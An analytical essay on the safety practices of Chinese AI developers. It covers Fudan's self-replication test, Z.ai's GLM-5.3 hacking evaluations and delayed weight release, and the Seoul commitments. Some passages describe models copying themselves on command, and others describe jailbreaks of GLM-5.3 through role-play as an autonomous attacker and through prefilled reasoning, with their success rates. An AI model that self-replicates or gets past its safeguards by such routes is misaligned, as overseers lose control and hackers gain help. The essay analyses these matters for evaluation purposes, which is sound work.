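In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a paper closer to frontier risk, *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. It is one of the papers that The Cognitive Revolution compares to Western work. The researchers gave two open-weight models agent tools and told each to make a working copy of itself. Meta's Llama model succeeded in 50 percent of attempts and Alibaba's Qwen model in 90 percent.

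Alibaba therefore had a public loss-of-control test of its own model, from researchers in a city about an hour by train from its headquarters. Repeating the test on each new Qwen model would be fairly cheap, because it needs no laboratory or human volunteers. Alibaba could have published this test even if it wasn't ready to publish the full set that SemiAnalysis looked for.

Seven months after Fudan declared that models had passed the red line for self-replication, Shanghai AI Lab put most models in the green zone. The two groups probably used different thresholds, since a model copying itself when told to is much less alarming than one doing it unasked. Alibaba might reasonably cite this disagreement about what the result means as a reason not to panic, but it doesn't explain why a developer wouldn't publish the number.

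### Why good research may go unused

A method that works on a 7-billion-parameter model may fail on Kimi K3, which is about 400 times larger. This is a fair objection to Safe RLHF's original results. It applies less to SafeWork-R1, and least to Huawei and Zhejiang University's safer version of DeepSeek's R1, because they retrained a full-sized commercial model.

Universities also lack live products. A professor can show that a filter catches 90 percent of dangerous requests without learning how many paying customers it annoys. Someone at the company still has to tune the filter, and a professor gains little by helping. Labenz describes the people who do safety work in China as mostly academics on ordinary academic careers, so they are likely to get more credit for their next paper than for spending six months improving a company's chatbot.

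The most serious objection is that Western companies ignore most academic safety research too. Without a baseline, an observer could mistake every unused Chinese paper for evidence of indifference. The observer could choose 20 academic safety methods from China and 20 from the United States, then count how many each country's leading developers use. If American developers used four and Chinese developers three, the difference would be far too small to explain the safety shortfall. If the counts were twelve and one, something would be blocking the Chinese methods in particular. To help find the cause, the observer could then count how many of 20 Chinese academic methods for making models more *capable* the Chinese developers use. If they use ten, they can evidently read and apply university research when they expect to profit from it.

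Even then, the result would rule out only a national shortage of safety know-how. Moonshot could still lack people who understand biological misuse, even if many were available to hire in Shanghai.

The likelihood ratios are about the same as for the CAC filing record, roughly 2 for a missing filter and 1 for a missing biological evaluation, because Chinese safety research is strong on filters but includes little work on biology.

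One recent method could provide a cleaner case. Many large Chinese models consist of numerous sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them to process any given word. At an event around this year's Shanghai conference, Labenz saw researchers present a way to concentrate hazardous abilities in particular experts, which a developer could then switch off or remove. An open-weight developer could in principle delete them before publishing the weights. Anthropic and the American firm AE Studio have published a similar method. The Chinese work had no public paper when Labenz described it, so an observer could note when one appears and track whether developers in either country adopt the method afterward.

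### Staff moves, joint papers and hiring

Joint papers show that a company's employees have at least encountered the research. Peking University worked with Tencent's WeChat AI team on hidden "backdoors" in agents, and Tsinghua University wrote a security framework for the agent OpenClaw with Ant Group, as AI Safety in China reported. CAICT and two universities applied their research to a product more directly by disclosing a flaw in OpenClaw together with a patch.

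Longer lists of names are weaker evidence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists Yang Yaodong among its contributors, alongside staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent. But the list covers anyone who provided content or comments, and some of them may never have spoken to each other.

Following individuals would be more useful. An observer could search later technical reports for the names of everyone who has finished a doctorate in the key safety groups since 2023. If many of them joined Alibaba or DeepSeek but worked on coding and reasoning there, the companies had people with safety skills and used them for other work. If nearly all of them stayed in universities or went abroad, a know-how gap inside the companies would be more plausible. The same check works for the three Z.ai contributors to the open-weight framework. If their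 names also appear on the next GLM report, they probably work closely enough on the model to influence it.

Hiring can show whether safety researchers or safety jobs are scarcer. When companies want safety researchers and can't find them, vacancies stay open and salaries rise. ChinaTalk instead describes plenty of talented people in Beijing who would love to work on AI safety full-time, but only a handful of jobs. That favours the incentive explanation, though only modestly, since keen applicants may lack the skills or experience that companies want.

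ByteDance's new AI data and safety department is harder to interpret. It is a top-level unit beside Seed, the company's model-building team, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, and the unit grew out of a data team set up in 2023. This background suggests a focus on content safety and data quality rather than frontier risk. But the unit also finds and cleans data for ByteDance's models, so its staff would be well placed to remove material on biological weapons before training. Job adverts for biologists, or a passage on pathogens in the next Seed technical report, would be evidence that ByteDance has asked them to do so.

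## Judging whether frontier-risk evaluations appear without outside pressure

A developer's safety staff can spend all their time on what regulators or customers demand. To judge how much the developer cares about frontier risk for its own reasons, an observer has to look at the tests it runs without outside pressure.

In the earlier model, the benefit b can come partly from outside pressure and partly from the developer's own concern. Suppose two skilled companies (k = 1) both have b = 6, so both reach s = 6. A law supplies 5 of the first company's 6 units of benefit but only 1 of the second's. While the law is in force, the two look the same. If it disappears, the first company's s falls to 1 and the second's only to 5.

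### Four degrees of pressure

| Degree | Example | What a competent evaluation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Required by law | A regulator blocks any launch that lacks the test | The developer has the skill or can buy it |
| Promised in a pledge | A company signs an international commitment to test | It has the skill and wants to look reliable |
| Prompted by critics or buyers | A bank asks for results before it signs a contract | It has the skill and responds to sales or embarrassment |
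| Begun unasked | A developer tests for a danger that no outsider has raised | It has the skill and some concern of its own |

Few evaluations happen without any outside pressure. A company might test for biological risks because it expects a law next year, or because the graduates it wants to hire care about those risks. An observer should therefore list every law, pledge, criticism and customer request that could have prompted the test, and compare their dates with the date the work began. Using the publication date instead can make something that happened halfway through the work look like its cause.

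Quality matters as well, since beginner's mistakes in a test that nobody asked for suggest a lack of know-how.

### What to check in a published evaluation

The observer should first check which dangers a safety chapter covers, since even a long one may contain nothing about frontier risk. The chapter should describe the method in enough detail for another team to repeat it, including the number of tasks and attempts, the tools the model had, and whether the testers switched off its refusals. A model that refuses to try a task will look harmless even if it could do it. The chapter should also give numbers for safeguards as well as abilities.

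The evaluation also needs a threshold. Suppose a developer reports that its model makes beginners 12 percent faster at a harmless stand-in for growing a pathogen. If it had announced beforehand that anything above 10 percent would stop the release, readers would know that the release should stop. Without a threshold, the developer could call any result reassuring, whether it was 12 percent or 30.

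Test results that appear three months after a model's release are too late to inform that release, and SemiAnalysis found very few Chinese results that appeared in time.

The best sign of a serious evaluation is that its result changed a decision. Companies rarely retrain or cancel a model just for show, because doing so costs far more than publishing a report.

### What Z.ai measured in GLM-5.3

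On 14 August 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its own service and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

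Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives results on three hacking tests and acknowledges that this ability grew "faster than we expected".

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and triggering flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: attacks built within six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 |

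The card documents the method well. It lists the number of tasks, the software and settings, and the few websites the model could reach, which were restricted to prevent cheating. It also explains that Z.ai adjusted the six hours for how fast each model produces text, so they aren't clock time. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, notes that this is enough for outsiders to repeat or dispute the tests.

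Later outside tests support Z.ai's warning. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model, a difference that could be due to chance. So Z.ai can measure hacking ability competently, and it drew roughly the right conclusion about its own model.

The card also has no results on biological or chemical misuse or on loss of control. It doesn't report how often GLM-5.3 refuses malicious requests, and it sets no threshold at which Z.ai would keep a model's weights private.

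Z.ai also worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Together they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. This work is useful and measured what the model can do for defenders, but it didn't measure whether the safeguards would stop an attacker.

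Z.ai's published tests are also good advertising. A high CyberGym score appeals to customers who want a model to check their software, so Z.ai had a reason to publish it even if it didn't care about hackers misusing the model. A score that wouldn't attract customers, such as how often the model helps someone who claims to be a criminal, would be better evidence of concern about misuse.

### What changed before the weights came out

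Z.ai said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while allowing defensive testing. It also limited the most sensitive hacking functions to vetted partners, but it could apply that limit only on its own service. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control what people did with the weights once they were public.

The released model had safeguards, but they were easy to bypass. The unmodified model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But asking it to play an autonomous attacker worked 64 percent of the time, and writing the beginning of its reasoning for it worked 92 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues report that their attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Part of that difference comes from openness, because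 people who use a closed model through its developer's service usually can't edit its reasoning.

The security firm Irregular got a worse result than Anthropic did. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks and completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular may have made its requests sound less criminal than Anthropic's. That would match the behavior of GLM-5.2, which in the summer refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose and accepted the rest.

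It is therefore unclear whether the delay improved anything. An observer could have found out by sending a few hundred disguised requests to Z.ai's service on 14 August and again two weeks later. If refusals had risen from, say, 20 to 60 percent, Z.ai would have used the time well. The test would still have missed changes that Z.ai made only to the weights.

The delay may not have cost Z.ai much either. It was already selling GLM-5.3 by subscription and through its API, and no other company could host the model and compete for those sales during the two weeks before the weights came out.

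The wait may also have been shorter than planned. Noze dates the weights to 25 August, while Z.ai's announcement came on the 28th. On the 26th Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, and made its weights available the same day. Users of the website OpenRouter had already been trying it under the name Ox Alpha, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the full model.

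Z.ai may have had good reasons not to delay Flash's release, since Flash is less capable and Z.ai had just spent nearly two weeks examining the larger model. But Anthropic found that Flash could also chain several known flaws into one attack, using about $20 of computing. If Z.ai tested Flash for this before releasing it, publishing the result would have taken almost no effort.

The full model's licence also requires companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access to the model. This could make a large cloud company keep filters in place for its many customers. But small hosting firms need no review, and Flash's licence has no such clause.

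### Whether Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to hack

If the hacking ability appeared by accident, Z.ai was responding to a surprise, but if Z.ai trained for it, the company was managing a risk it had created.

Axios reported that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, but the business news site KrASIA reported that Z.ai hadn't trained it as a dedicated security model and that the skill emerged from longer, more varied training in software engineering. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* offers a way to reconcile the two accounts: Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its ability to turn those flaws into attacks then grew more than the company intended.

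The scores fit that account fairly well, since ExploitBench rose 30 points and CyberGym only 7.3. But GLM-5.2 already scored 77.2 on CyberGym, which left little room to improve. GLM-5.3 closed about 32 percent of the gap to a perfect score on CyberGym and about 40 percent on ExploitBench, so the surprise was probably less lopsided than the point gains suggest.

Building a working attack is a separate and harder step than finding a flaw, and KrASIA reported that Z.ai considers GLM-5.3 better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation. But GLM-5.3 improved at both. A developer that rewards a model for finding flaws should therefore plan, before training starts, to test whether the model is also getting better at attacks. Z.ai could show that it had done this by publishing scores from several points during training. Moonshot's later comparison of K3.1 Pro with and without security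 data was more informative in this respect, because it showed how much of the skill came from that data.

### The pressure on Z.ai before August

No known law required Z.ai to test GLM-5.3 for hacking ability or to delay releasing its weights, but the company was under a lot of other pressure. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 performed as well as leading American models in two security firms' tests. Researchers at one of the firms, Graphistry, suggested that Z.ai might have trained it illegally on the outputs of American models. Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment.

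Governments were also watching. On 8 July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release. UK AISI put it four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 had refused none of SaferAI's tasks, and Kimi K3 had brought more attention to Chinese open models in July. By then, Chinese officials had discussed export restrictions with AI companies, and the Trump administration was considering rules for open models.

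So the delay belongs in the table's third row, "prompted by critics or buyers", though nobody outside Z.ai can be sure. Some of the criticism came too late to have caused the delay. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with strong hacking skills, and the American assessments of GLM-5.3 came out in September.

Moonshot faced similar pressure but published K3's weights on schedule, four days after two governments described the model's hacking skills. Such pressure was evidently not enough to make every Chinese developer wait. Z.ai may have cared more, or had more to worry about, since GLM-5.3 was considerably better than K3 at building attacks.

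### How far GLM-5.3 favours each explanation

Suppose that, under this much pressure, a company like Keen, which values safety but lacks skill, would stage a release this way 30 percent of the time. A company like Able, which has the skill but gains little from safety, might do so 20 percent of the time, because the delay was a small sacrifice. The delay then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67 (20/30), which slightly favours the explanation that know-how is lacking.

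Z.ai's silence about its safeguards favours the incentive explanation. The company said it was strengthening them, and measuring a refusal rate takes far less skill than running 869 attack-building tasks. But a company that tried hard and failed might also hide the result, so the likelihood ratio for the incentive explanation shouldn't be much above 1.5, which almost exactly offsets the other observation.

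The case is more useful against the extreme versions of each explanation. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights and taught the model to refuse at least the crudest hacking requests, so it isn't completely indifferent to hacking. It also knows how to test for hacking.

Z.ai's record on biology is weak evidence that it lacks the incentive to test for frontier risks rather than the know-how. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more freely than American models did, and GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, so it probably retains much of that knowledge. Yet the only dangerous-capability results Z.ai published with GLM-5.3 concern hacking, which overlaps with the coding skills it sells. A full biological evaluation would need outside experts, but Z.ai could have rerun a public set of questions and counted the refusals on its own.

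### Promises in Seoul and in China

In May 2024, companies at an AI summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed, including three from China: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

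Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, and none of those twelve was Chinese. If the eight that hadn't were a random selection of the twenty, all three Chinese companies would be among them about one time in twenty, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But five companies from elsewhere hadn't published one either, including Mistral, and nobody attributes Mistral's failure to publish to a lack of know-how in France.

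Writing a framework takes some knowledge of what to measure, but by 2025 a company could copy the structure from a dozen public examples, or from the framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in Chinese that July. Missing the deadline by a few months fits either explanation, but a delay of well over a year looks more like a lack of interest, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2 in favour of the incentive explanation.

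Zhipu has come closest to catching up. Three of its employees helped write the open-weight framework of November 2026, 21 months after the Seoul deadline, but the framework is a general proposal rather than a company policy.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments organised by an industry alliance with close ties to CAICT. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers before release and to be open about what the models can and can't do. These promises are easier to keep than the Seoul ones because they don't require a company to publish thresholds. A company that tests its chatbot only for obscenity could also claim to have kept the promise to test.

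DeepSeek did not sign when companies renewed the commitments in 2025. It may have objected to something in them or just not bothered. Its absence is a poor guide to its behaviour, because that September it published safety details about R1 for its peer reviewers without a renewed pledge requiring it to.

An observer could check whether the pledges matter by comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. If five of ten companies in each group published a frontier-risk test within two years, the pledges probably made no difference.

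### Share listings, hired testers and a new department

Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Companies listing there must describe the main risks to their business, then report every year on environmental, social and governance matters. Any AI safety disclosures in these documents are therefore closer to a legal requirement than to a voluntary evaluation. Lawyers write the risk sections largely to protect the company from lawsuits by investors who lose money, so a warning that criminals might misuse a model is almost no evidence that anyone tested for it.

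If Zhipu or MiniMax separated safety from other research spending in its accounts, outsiders could start to tell whether the company resembles Able, which spends little on its weak safeguards, or Keen, which spends a lot. They would also need to know how much of the money went to content safety, which could easily take most of it.

Investors seem to reward capability. KrASIA reported that by late June Zhipu's shares had risen more than 2,000 percent since the listing, helped by enthusiasm for GLM-5.2. They fell 3.6 percent on the day the company announced GLM-5.3 and its delay. The fall could reflect the delay, disappointment with the model or ordinary price movement, so it isn't evidence that investors punish caution.

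Zhipu has also said that it hires NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before release. That makes a lack of in-house skill a weaker excuse, if NetEase knows how to do the work. ChinaTalk reports a similar arrangement between SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, and the testing firm RealAI. But the GLM-5.3 card doesn't mention NetEase, and ChinaTechNews doesn't include NetEase in its list of partners. Zhipu could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing one NetEase report, with the dangerous details removed.

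ByteDance's AI data and safety department, whose existence became public in August 2026, is even harder to place on the scale. It gives ByteDance a way to run evaluations, but the company may not have asked it to run any on frontier risks. The department operates alongside the model-building team rather than as part of it, so its head could in principle object to a release without going through the people who built the model. If such an objection delayed a Seed model, that would be good evidence that the department has real power.

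### Why an unpublished evaluation looks like none

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a Chinese developer ran a biological-risk test on its latest model. If developers in its position publish only 20 percent of such tests, silence lowers that chance just to 55 percent. (There is a 48 percent chance that it ran a test and kept quiet, and a 40 percent chance that it ran none. 48 divided by 88 is about 0.55.)

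For a different developer, working where 90 percent of such tests reach the public, the same silence would lower the chance that it ran tests from 60 to 13 percent. Silence from an American company that usually publishes its tests is therefore much stronger evidence that it ran none than silence from DeepSeek.

Developers have decent reasons to keep some results private. A detailed biological evaluation might show an attacker which steps the model helps with most. The Seoul commitments allowed companies to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial secrets. A worse reason is that a developer that finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway may not want a record of what it knew. In that case, running the test did not improve safety.

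Publishing only the good results can also mislead readers. Suppose a developer tests ten models and publishes results for the four that did well. Readers will see a perfect record even though the other six failed. The developer would prevent this by promising, before anyone runs a named test, to publish the result.

A developer could also prove that it had a test report when it released a model, without revealing the details. On release day, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, a short code that changes if even one letter of the report does. A regulator or journalist who later saw the report could check it against the fingerprint. This costs practically nothing and takes no special skill, so a developer that refused a request to do it could not easily blame a lack of know-how.

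### Western evaluations under the same standard

Western developers also did most of their testing under outside pressure. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI did let an outside group test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, although no law or international pledge required this. But the tests were preliminary, and OpenAI had reputational reasons to look careful.

Soon afterwards, in July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test for biological and cyber risks, among others. Anthropic published its first frontier safety policy that September, and OpenAI published one in December. The Seoul commitments, the European Union's code of practice and California's law followed. A long American safety report from 2026 therefore belongs partly in the first two rows of the table, and anyone who compares it with a Chinese model card is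 comparing the two countries' rules as well as their companies.

One way to adjust for this is to count only the tests that go beyond what the rules require. Suppose an American developer publishes ten frontier-risk tests, six of them required by a law or code, while a Chinese developer publishes two and isn't required to publish any. The gap is eight tests in total but two once the required tests are excluded. This count probably understates how much the American developer would do on its own, since it might have run some of the six without the requirement.

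The same care applies to staged releases. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at building cyberattacks, whereas Z.ai's restrictions ended when it released the weights. The American approach is safer, but it is also easier for a company that earns its money by selling access, because it can keep charging registered customers. Permanent restrictions would require Z.ai to give up the open releases that made it well known, so with the same level of concern about hackers, it would be less cautious.
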